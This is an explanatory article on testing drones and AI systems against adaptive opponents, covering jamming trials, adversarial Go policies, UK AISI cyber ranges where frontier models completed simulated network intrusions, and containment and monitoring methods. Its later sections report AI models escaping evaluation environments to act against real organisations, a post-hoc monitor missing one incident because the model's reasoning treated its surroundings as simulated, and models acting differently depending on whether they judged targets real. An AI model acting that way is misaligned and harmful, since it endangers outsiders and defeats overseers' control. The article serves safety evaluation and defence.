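Fourteen drone makers took part in a US test under the Drone Dominance program between 24 August and 2 September, and three companies supplied the jamming, according to LB.ua's *РЕБ української Phantom Defense випробували у США в межах програми Drone Dominance* (2026). One of the three, the Ukrainian firm Phantom Defense, also intercepted the drones' video. It said its equipment had suppressed drones, but 24tv.ua's *Українська РЕБ глушила дрони на військовій базі США* pointed out that it didn't publish how many, which models or what share of its attempts worked. The firm sells jammers, so it gains from such a claim, and the public can't tell how much of the reported success was due to the jammers and how much to weaknesses in the drones.

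Jamming tests can also be irrelevant to some entrants. Skycutter, the British company that won the first Gauntlet, entered a drone that operators can steer through an optical fibre, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). A drone steered this way has no radio link to jam, so a fair test needs a range with trees, power lines and corners that could snag or break the fibre.

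Even these trials are small compared with the war they imitate. Each of the fourteen companies had to deliver 120 drones, for a total of 1,680. According to an Army official quoted by CBS News, Russia makes about 600,000 small first-person-view drones a month, which operators fly by watching the drone's video. At that rate, Russia makes 1,680 in about two hours.

### Combat as a test

Two of the four companies under contract for the Alaska project were Ukrainian, and they skipped the American trials to fly their drones in the war at home. One had already met the contract's testing requirements, though it isn't clear whether its combat flights counted towards them. The other was rebuilding after a Russian strike destroyed its production facilities.

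Combat supplies nearly everything that test ranges lack. The enemy operates the jammers and uses decoys that it relies on to protect its own vehicles, and tired soldiers use the drone in the rain. Combat also exposes faults that nobody thought to test for. A drone that keeps hitting targets for months while the Russians study its wreckage has passed a test that no American range can offer.

The equipment's success rate is much harder to establish, because combat reports often give successes without attempts. *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers* (Mukhina, 2026) credits Phantom Defense with stopping more than 7,000 drones in a year, or about 19 a day. That would be about 88 per cent of the drones if 8,000 flew over the area, but about 10 per cent if 70,000 did. To calculate the rate, Ukrainian troops would have to know how many drones came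 over unnoticed, and those are the hardest to count.

Commanders also don't assign drones at random. They may send the one they trust most into the worst jamming, as in this invented example:

| | Light jamming | Heavy jamming | All flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 56 hits in 80 (70%) | 4 hits in 20 (20%) | 60 in 100 |
| Drone B | 16 hits in 20 (80%) | 24 hits in 80 (30%) | 40 in 100 |

Drone B does better under both light and heavy jamming, but drone A has the better overall record because it flew mostly where the jamming was light. A buyer who saw only the last column would choose the worse drone. To avoid this, soldiers would have to record the strength of the jamming on every flight, and few have the instruments or the time. When a drone doesn't come back, its recordings are often lost too, so engineers have the least data on the flights they could learn the most from.

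The Gauntlet rankings don't show how much weight buyers should give a war record. TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO* reports that four entrants with direct ties to Ukrainian drone makers reached Fort Carson, and all four missed the top five in their categories. Skycutter, whose winning drone came from a Ukrainian design, fell from first place in the first Gauntlet to fourth in the long-range category of the second. The trials may have missed qualities that matter at the front, or competitors may have improved in six months. The scoring may also have contributed, since judges counted soldiers' opinions and each company's manufacturing as well as its flights. Separate scores for each lane, with the number of attempts, would help buyers tell these explanations apart.

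## Adding an opponent who adapts

If drone makers can change their software between flights in a week-long trial but the jammers stay the same, only one side can learn. By the end of the week, the drones cope better with those particular jammers, and their scores are higher than they would be against a crew that had spent the week studying the drones.

A real opponent adapts quickly during a flight and more slowly between flights. During a flight, a jammer crew can change frequency as soon as the drone seems to have recovered. Between flights, the crew can study its recordings, borrow a stronger transmitter or try a method that doesn't involve radio. A test range can represent the quick changes with one skilled crew in one afternoon, but it has to bring the crew back to represent the slower ones.

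### Why random disturbance isn't enough

Testers often disturb a system at random, with gusts, static or lost messages. This imitates weather and worn-out equipment fairly well, but it is a poor stand-in for an enemy, who can learn from earlier attempts and improve.

Suppose the drone loses its way only under one particular combination of jammer power, frequency and starting moment, and that each of these has 20 possible settings. There are 8,000 combinations, so 60 flights with different random combinations have a 0.75 per cent chance of including the bad one. A jammer crew that can watch the drone needs at most 60 flights to find it. The crew tries the 20 power levels and keeps the one that makes the drone wander most, then does the same with the frequency and the starting moment.

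This works only if each setting does some visible harm by itself. If the drone flies perfectly until all three are right, the crew has to guess too. So it matters how much the crew can learn from the drone's behaviour when it is in trouble, and testers can measure that.

An opponent can also choose conditions that aren't on the list of settings, which a random-number generator can't do. Methods borrowed from civilian industry don't solve this problem by themselves. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) argues that much civilian technology is useful for defence, but that civilian development was not meant to anticipate contested and adversarial conditions.

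### Five kinds of opponent

Testers can choose among several kinds of opponent, listed here roughly from the least to the most adaptable.

| Opponent | Cost | Repeatability | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted threat | Low | Exact | Any reaction to the system |
| Replay of known tactics | Moderate, since somebody has to collect the tactics | Nearly exact | Anything the enemy has invented since |
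| Automated search for failures | Computer time and a good simulator | Exact, if testers save the inputs | Failures outside the settings it can vary |
| Human red team | High | Poor | Whatever this team doesn't know or has no time to try |
| Learning opponent | High to train, low per run afterwards | Good once testers freeze it | Weaknesses that the simulator lacks |

A scripted jammer might switch on in the fourth minute of every drone flight. This is the right choice for comparing two versions of the drone, since any large difference in the results probably comes from the drone. But the script becomes less useful over time, because developers who know when the jamming starts will prepare for it, sometimes without meaning to. Trainers have the same complaint about cyber ranges. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) quotes Simon Vernon of the SANS Institute, a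 security training company, as saying that they often feel "static", and reports that speakers thought AI could make them more responsive.

Replay copies a real enemy's observed tactics, such as the order in which a Russian crew changed frequencies one night. It is more realistic than a script an engineer made up, but like replayed network traffic, it can't respond to what the drone does.

In an automated search, a computer flies the drone in a simulator, scores how close each flight came to failure, keeps the conditions that did the most harm, and varies them again. This produces a list of bad situations, some of which will come from faults in the simulator, so testers have to fly the worst few with a real drone.

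Human red teams can question the test's assumptions. For example, they may notice that the drone always lands in the same field and wait for it there. But no two runs against a human team are alike, and human teams are expensive, especially on a large scale. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia has run the Locked Shields exercise every year since 2010. In 2026, 16 international teams tried to keep a national-scale power grid running during an attack, according to the SANS Institute (2026), which built the power system for the exercise.

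A learning opponent is a program that plays against the system thousands or millions of times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever worked. It learns a strategy that responds to what the system does, whereas an automated search produces a list of conditions. It usually has to learn in simulation because no range could supply that many live flights. Testers can freeze the trained opponent and run it against several systems, but it then stops adapting, and developers can learn to beat it as they would a script.

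On cyber ranges, at least, testers can now use general-purpose AI agents as opponents that improvise, instead of having to hire people. These agents have wide knowledge and change their plans when something fails, and testers can run as many copies in parallel as they can pay for.

### Eight Marines and a Go program

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes how a squad of US Marines tested a DARPA robot meant to detect approaching people. Engineers spent six days improving the system while the Marines walked around it. On the seventh day, the engineers parked it at a traffic circle and asked the Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held fir branches and walked like a tree.

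The system had learned from people walking, and the Marines weren't walking, so more examples of walking Marines, in every kind of light and weather, would not have helped much. The Marines needed no knowledge of software, although six days in front of the robot had shown them what it usually encountered. The story is an anecdote from Phil Root, a DARPA official, and includes no information on how well the system did on ordinary approaches, so it gives no failure rate. But it shows that a useful opponent can require little time and equipment, since the whole exercise took one day and a cardboard box.

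The other case involves KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat a frozen copy of it, and the best won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Ordinary amateurs could beat these programs, which won by leading KataGo into building a large ring of stones that it rated as safe until it was too late to save. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

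KataGo had already played millions of games against itself, which is a kind of adaptive opponent. But those opponents all played as KataGo did, and self-play gave them no incentive to try something so odd.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first added positions from the known attack to KataGo's training, the second trained KataGo and its attackers against each other for nine rounds, and the third replaced the network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of their games against them, respectively, mostly with variations on the same ring.

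Go is in some ways easier to defend than a town, because its rules are fixed and nothing is hidden. But the attacker could practise on an exact copy of KataGo as often as the researchers liked, whereas a jammer crew gets a limited number of chances at a drone. Despite these differences, after developers fix a weakness, testers on a range should repeat the old attack to check the repair, then give the opponent time to look for a new one. If they only repeat the old attack, they will pass systems that, like the repaired KataGo, resist it but can still be beaten by a new one.

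### The Last Ones, a range with a planned route

The most thoroughly reported experiments with adaptive attackers on a cyber range come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, often before their release. The experiments test the AI model, and the network serves as its environment. They also show how well the network withstands the model's attacks, so they are relevant to choosing an opponent.

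AISI began with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player exploits a prepared flaw to find hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved on because the puzzles were unrealistic and fairly simple, and hardly represented a defender's monitoring. Models were also running out of puzzles to solve. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

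"The Last Ones" imitates an attack on a company. Its designers divided the network into four sections and planted weaknesses that form a chain of 32 steps, each of which makes the next possible. The model starts with access to the network and works alone. Because the designers know the route, they can count how many steps each attempt completes.

In August 2024, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average with a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 with the same budget. The best single attempt until then had reached step 22. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and took no skill on the evaluators' part.

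In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* instead gives GPT-5.5 three, and reports six for a newer version of Mythos. Later, Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can now download, finished once in ten attempts, while the best closed models had reached six and seven, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. The same article notes that the steps take different amounts of work, so a model that stops at step 16 isn't necessarily halfway.

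A planned route makes a test fair and easy to score, and guarantees that somebody can pass it. But the score only shows whether a model can find a route the designers already know. A company's real network has no planned route, or at least none that anyone has mapped.

AISI also says that its ranges up to then lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. Such a penalty can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did, and attempts are independent. An attacker who can retry without consequence has a 90 per cent chance of getting in within 22 attempts. If each failed attempt instead has an even chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever getting in drops to about 18 per cent. A one-in-ten score is therefore much less alarming for a network with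 a good security team than for one that nobody watches.

AISI said that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the institute "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. To find out, AISI planned ranges with hardened systems, automatic protection on each machine and defenders responding in real time.

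### Zero Energy, a range with no planned route

Zero Energy is the hardest range AISI has built since. It imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, based on another outlet's summary, that the reviewers found no complete route to the goal.

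Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes a network with three separately administered parts, for office work, network management and research. Staff log in once for all services, administrators use a dedicated computer for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines looks for attacks. Each model starts from a computer connected to the network, without a password for any of the company's accounts. AISI gave the models the objective of gaining administrator control over the research part, but no hints.

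| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

All three are OpenAI models. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs had cost the median amount, the total would be about $2,000.

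No human red team could repeat a test this way. Diario TI reports that the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place from 10 to 13 November. Twelve 15-hour runs would take more than a week back to back, so at least some must have run at the same time, each against a fresh copy of the network and with no memory of the others.

Without a planned route, a failure is hard to interpret. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, the model might have been too weak, or the network might have had no way in. The Astra models' successes showed that the network, as AISI had built it, did have a way in. The models also behaved in ways that earlier ranges had not brought out, forming hypotheses about the protected services, devising experiments to check them and building their own tools. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the models found attack paths that the builders had not intentionally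 placed.

Some of the weaknesses the models found were faults in the range itself, not in the company network it imitated. A misconfigured router, which AISI's review had missed, let the models reach internal servers from their starting computer, so they could skip breaking into the outer machines. Testers call such a start "assumed compromise" because it treats the attacker as already inside. Many use it on purpose, but here it was an accident. Checks that forbidden connections fail are meant to catch such faults, and they matter more when the opponent is good, because an attacker who probes everything will probe the range's own faults too.

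The fault affects conclusions about the network more than comparisons between the models, provided all three started from the same position. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. It ran all the tests with the internet switched off, which was sensible given its report that models in other tests on its ranges had reached outsiders.

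AISI's report devotes many pages to how Zero Energy differs from a real company, and these differences don't all skew the results in the same direction.

- The network had no security staff, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. That favours the attacker. A run of 15 hours and 73 million tokens creates a lot of activity for someone to notice.
- AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they worked poorly on nested virtual machines. The software updates dated from before September 2026. Both probably made the task easier.
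- The network had no real users, who can hinder an attacker as well as help one.
- It had no cloud services, so it is unclear how the result carries over to the many organisations that rely on them.
- It was small and lacked the clutter of a real office network. That favours the defender.
- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so the results describe what the models can do and not what a customer could get the public versions to do.

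AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That is reasonable for the models' abilities, since better tools, more money or a human adviser could only have improved their results. But the models might do worse against a company with a security team, which nobody tested. The range included the hardened systems and automatic protection that AISI had planned in April, but not the defenders it had also planned, who would respond in real time.

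The NCSC interpreted the results similarly. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said they don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

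The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict AISI's conclusion. Both can be right, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two evaluators used different targets. Irregular also measured evasion, the ability to avoid detection, and found almost no progress, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent. If that result holds on a network like Zero Energy, defenders who watch their alarms might have stopped some of the runs that AISI counted as solved.

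### An opponent who knows too much

Most criticism of test ranges is about opponents who are too weak, but an opponent can also be too strong because, even without cheating, it knows more than a real enemy would. A jammer crew that has read the test schedule knows when and where the drone will take off. On a small range with only one street to fly down, it may also know the route. A red team that eats lunch with the drone's engineers hears about the bug they haven't fixed yet.

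An all-knowing red team can lead a programme to spend money on protection against an attack that no real enemy could mount, or an army to reject a drone that would have saved lives. Officers who have lost every exercise to such a team may also stop taking red teams seriously. An opponent who always wins or always loses also can't show which of two systems is better. For example, both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so time and cost distinguish them but the number of solved runs doesn't.

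An opponent with unrealistic knowledge is still useful for finding weaknesses. Wang and colleagues' programs could consult a copy of KataGo's network during training, which few real opponents could do. But after the programs found the ring of stones, a human could use it from memory. Testers can let a well-informed opponent look for a weakness, then assess how hard it would be for a less informed opponent to find or copy it.

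They can do this by running the test with several levels of knowledge and reporting all of them. In this invented example, a crew of four tries to make the drone fail to find the vehicle, and gets ten searches at the end of each period:

| What the crew knows | Failures after a day | After a week | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has watched the drone fly | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Has a captured drone | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
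| Has a copy of the software | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A commander whose enemy has probably recovered a crashed drone can use the middle row. The columns show how quickly the drone's advantage wears off, and therefore how often its makers need to change it. Reporting only that the drone failed in 4 of 10 searches would be accurate but nearly useless. With ten searches per cell, the results also have a wide margin of error.

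For a human opponent, the report should give the number of people, their skill, the hours they spent and what they knew beforehand. The Defense Science Board's six tiers are a useful shorthand for skill and resources, but they indicate little about how much a team knew about the system it attacked. For an AI opponent, the report should give the exact model, its tools, its budget, its starting position, any help from people and whether its safeguards were on. In both cases, the report should include the number of failed attempts and when the testers stopped, because a week without a successful attack shows only that this opponent found nothing in that time.

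The report should also include the date. If AISI had used only GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, it would have recorded that Zero Energy withstood every attack. GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, got into the same network every time. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's abilities during 2027, so an opponent that looks unfairly strong for a company's tests today may be ordinary within a year.

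## Keeping the test inside the range

An opponent good enough to find weaknesses that a network's builders missed may also find a way off the range. A software fault alone may send a drone over the fence. Range staff therefore need containment measures to keep a test's effects inside the range. These protect outsiders but also limit what testers can learn.

### Fences for drones

Range staff start by working out a hazard area, the ground on which anything from the test could come down, and clearing people from it. If the drone from the earlier example loses power at a height of 120 metres while flying at 25 metres a second, it falls for about five seconds and lands up to 125 metres further on. If it loses its way with half an hour of battery left, it could fly 45 kilometres in any direction, and staff would have to clear a circle of about 6,400 square kilometres.

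Ranges use flight termination to keep a drone from leaving the test area. The drone carries a receiver, separate from its own software, that cuts the motors when a safety officer sends a command. If the officer needs three seconds to notice the problem and act, the drone covers another 75 metres, so a margin of about 200 metres around the planned flight area is enough in calm air.

A geofence is a boundary stored on board the drone, which turns back or lands by itself when it reaches that boundary. No officer has to intervene, but the drone must know its own position. A drone receiving false satellite signals may be two kilometres outside the fence while its software places it in the middle of the range. Jamming can also block the termination command. Ranges can track the drone with their own radar, send the command on a separate frequency, and set the motors to stop whenever that signal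 disappears. But a jammer strong enough to drown out the signal then ends every flight, so testers cannot learn how the drone copes with heavy jamming. CODE's engineers avoided this by simulating the jamming without disrupting the real signals.

Some tests also have a safety pilot, who sits in the aircraft or stands on the ground with a remote control and takes over when the software does something dangerous. The pilot can recognise dangers that nobody listed beforehand, but needs time to react. One pilot may also step in sooner than another, so two otherwise identical flights can end at different points.

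### Run-time assurance

The Department of Defense notes that when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It lists run-time assurance among the methods for testing such machines. Because the autonomous software may be too complicated for anyone to verify, engineers add a simple controller that they can verify and a monitor that decides whether the software or the controller flies the aircraft.

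The drone's simple controller might only be able to brake and hover. At every check, the monitor calculates whether the drone could still stop in time if the simple controller took over at the next check. If so, the autonomous software stays in control; otherwise, the simple controller takes over at once.

Suppose the drone is flying towards a wall at 15 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 15²/(2 × 5), or 22.5 metres, to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the drone covers 7.5 metres between checks, so the simple controller has to take over once the wall is less than 30 metres away.

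Engineers can then change the autonomous software between flights without verifying all of it again. But the monitor protects only against hazards it can measure. It won't brake for a power line that its sensors miss, and, like a geofence, it is unreliable when the position data are wrong.

The controller can also hide the behaviour being tested. If the autonomous software would always turn away 20 metres from a wall, but the controller always stops the drone at about 30 metres, testers never see the turn. If the software would have crashed instead, they never see that either. Suppose the controller takes over in 12 of 100 approaches and the other 88 succeed. Testers who leave out the takeovers will report 100 per cent success in 88 flights, and testers who count them as crashes will report 88 per cent success in 100. The software's own success rate could be anywhere between the two, so the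 report should give the number of takeovers separately.

Testers can narrow this gap by flying the drone more slowly. At 5 metres a second, the controller doesn't need to act until the wall is 5 metres away, but the software then has more time to decide than it would at full speed. Testers can also simulate a wall over an open field, but this doesn't test the camera. For a cheap drone, the best solution may be to switch the controller off and let the drone hit the wall of an empty building.

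### Sealing a cyber range

A cyber range uses several barriers in case one fails, because a self-spreading weapon can escape through a single forgotten connection. The range runs on its own equipment, or at least its own virtual machines, with no route to other networks. Outgoing traffic controls block any connection to a destination that staff have not put on an approved list. Monitoring detects attempts to get past these barriers, and wiping the machines afterwards removes anything the test left behind.

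Staff can check whether the range is isolated by trying to reach their own server on the internet from every machine on the range. If any machine gets a response, the range is open. Staff have to repeat this test before each series of runs, because somebody may have changed a setting since the last check.

Every barrier, physical or digital, removes something that the system would meet in use.

| Barrier | What it removes | What testers may get wrong |
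|---|---|---|
| Clearing the hazard area | Bystanders and traffic | How often the drone mistakes a civilian for a soldier |
| Unarmed warheads | Blast and fragments | How much damage the weapon does, and to whom |
| Run-time controller | Near misses | How the autonomous software behaves close to danger |
| No internet access | Public tools, manuals and cloud services | How much an attacker could do with them |

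A perfectly contained test may therefore understate what a system can do, by an amount that depends on the test and the system. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range twelve times out of twelve with the internet switched off, so lack of access didn't hide its ability there. Success on a closed range shows that a model can do the task, but when a model fails, testers can't tell whether it was too weak or lacked a tool that it could have downloaded in a minute.

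### The incidents of 2026

AISI used to deal with this uncertainty by giving models internet access. In late July 2026, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately provided internet access, to match what a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

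The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, unusual data leaving a test machine set off a general security alarm, and staff ended every run within an hour. The actions had gone unnoticed for up to three days because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35. That would give rates of 21 and 3 per cent, but the runs weren't independent. Open access had weakened the barrier around the range, and it also let some agents use material that earlier ones had left on the public internet.

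Faults in the task contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise by the intended route, although AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with correct instructions. OpenAI (2026) added that the instructions named the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admitted it hadn't revisited that judgment quickly enough.

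Some of OpenAI's models had also left an isolated test environment that month. When OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past evaluation runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents across six runs in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All three happened in environments run by Irregular, the security company that also assessed GPT-6 Astra.

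Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that the access was there for realism and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. By either account, nobody had checked that both companies understood the range in the same way. The earliest of the three incidents was in April, and neither company noticed any of them until July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed either.

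Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, compared with one in twelve at AISI. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations have no internet connection, whereas AISI had opened its ranges on purpose, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the models behaved better in Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic's count was also incomplete. In August, while gathering material for outside reviewers, Anthropic came across a set of runs its search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity. Such a search is easier if a range keeps good records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers should be able to ask, months later, whether their runs went through a faulty configuration. An evaluator can answer only if it recorded which version ran, with which settings, and who approved them.

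### What the operators changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had finished the first phase of its reforms, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had also paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out the practices it now asks outside evaluators to follow when they test such models with reduced safeguards.

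AISI now requires staff to justify each internet connection, which it used to grant by default. Anthropic asks for sealed environments whose only outside connection is to the model, which runs on the developer's computers. Evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model under test try to break out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. By November OpenAI had gone further, and it now trains its own models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

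Live monitoring is harder on a cyber range than on an office network because the model is supposed to attack, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every attack would be useless. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to give the monitor a description of the exercise's scope, so that it can end the run and alert a person if the model goes outside it. In Anthropic's own tests, the monitor blocks a forbidden action before it happens. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and pause the model if staff can't resolve it in that time. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 actions in half an hour, so blocking in advance is much safer where mistakes affect outsiders.

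Monitors can also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three main incidents, the live blocking monitors caught them reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. A rule that checks each outgoing connection against a list of addresses avoids this problem because it doesn't use the model's explanations.

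Operators also changed the tasks. AISI and Anthropic now want evaluators to confirm that a task has a solution, because a model that can't find one tends to look outside the range. Anthropic also recommends stating limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts ("You do not have internet access"). A model wrongly told that it has no access has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In one of Irregular's scenarios, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Designers can avoid this by using web addresses ending in ".example" or ".test", which nobody can register, but the model can then tell that it is in a test, which may change its behaviour.

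A test range needs barriers as well as good instructions. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing the emergency shutdown.

### Opening the range in steps

Testers who need more realism than a closed range offers can add it gradually. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* summarises a proposal to start with simulated networks, move on to authorised destinations and allow outside access only in exceptional cases. Combined with the operators' new rules, this suggests requiring stricter approval at each step.

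1. Closed replica. The range has no route to the internet, and staff copy any software library the model needs onto it. The head of the test approves the runs once somebody has checked the seal, the monitor and the task's solvability.
2. Listed destinations. The model can reach a few named addresses through a gateway that records everything and blocks the rest. Where possible, it can download but not send. A security officer from outside the test team approves the list, which expires at the end of the series.
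3. Supervised outside contact. The model may act on outside systems whose owners have agreed in writing, while a person watches and approves each action that would change anything there. A senior official approves each test separately, after the team has shown that it can detect and stop a run that goes too far.

Open internet access of the kind AISI allowed in July doesn't fit any of these steps, because the people on the internet haven't agreed to take part.

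Testers should move up a step only if the result so far leaves their decision open. If a model takes over the closed replica every time, an official deciding whether to restrict it doesn't need to see it do so with internet access. If the model fails and the failure might be due to a missing tool, the next step is worth the risk, although adding the tool to the replica would be safer.

The same order suits a drone, which can fly first in a simulator or a netted cage, then over cleared ground with a run-time controller, and finally near volunteers, with an unarmed payload and a safety pilot. The range safety officer can approve the flights over cleared ground, but flights near volunteers also need their consent and approval from someone more senior.

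Supervision affects the results too. If a person needs two minutes to approve each of 300 actions, approvals add ten hours to the run, and every refusal gives the model a hint about where the limits are. Ending a run early also removes evidence, just as the run-time controller does when it stops the drone short of the wall. One of Anthropic's models abandoned its attack without prompting when it concluded that its target was real. A monitor that ended the run an hour earlier would have prevented harm, but nobody would have learned that the model would stop on its own.

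Testers can recover some of this evidence by restarting the model from a point in the recording. When Anthropic did this with the model that had stopped, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour the first time may have been luck. Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation for two newer models. They took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that they were in a simulation. Because they were right, Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world.

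## Choosing the runs and reading the numbers

Restarting a recorded run takes only computing time, but a live flight needs a range slot and a safety officer, and the drone may be lost. Suppose the drone's testers can make 100 live flights. They might use 50 for a designed experiment and 25 to find out where the drone starts to fail, and keep 25 in reserve for surprises. The split is a matter of judgment, but the testers should settle it before the first flight. Each group of flights serves a different purpose, so a success rate for all 100 together would mean very little.

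### Designed experiments

A designed experiment varies several conditions at once according to a plan, so that every flight provides evidence about every condition. For example, if fog, jamming and darkness can each be present or absent, there are eight combinations, and flying each one four times takes 32 flights. Sixteen of these are in fog and sixteen in clear air, and the flights are split evenly for jamming and darkness too. A team that changed one condition at a time would need 64 flights for equally precise comparisons, 16 in good conditions and 16 with each difficulty alone, and would never test fog and jamming together.

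This plan is a full factorial design, which includes every combination. With the drone's ten factors it would take 59,049 flights. Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, compare it with cheaper designs and what they give up. A fractional design uses only some of the combinations, with the result that analysts can't always tell two explanations apart. Suppose the testers fly four of the eight combinations:

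| Flight | Fog | Jamming | Darkness | Finds the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The simpler explanation for these results is that the drone fails in the dark, but they would be the same if it failed in fog alone and under jamming alone and coped with both together. Engineers usually assume that such odd combined effects are absent, which is reasonable for most machines. The assumption is riskier for software that chooses its own actions, because the drone might switch to a slower, more careful search when both its camera and its satellite receiver are impaired. One flight in the dark, without fog or jamming, would show which explanation is right.

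The fifteen-flight plan described earlier, known as a covering array, will expose any pair of settings that always causes failure, but Lanus and colleagues point out that it may not identify the cause. A single failed flight leaves up to 45 suspect pairs, and testers need further flights to narrow them down.

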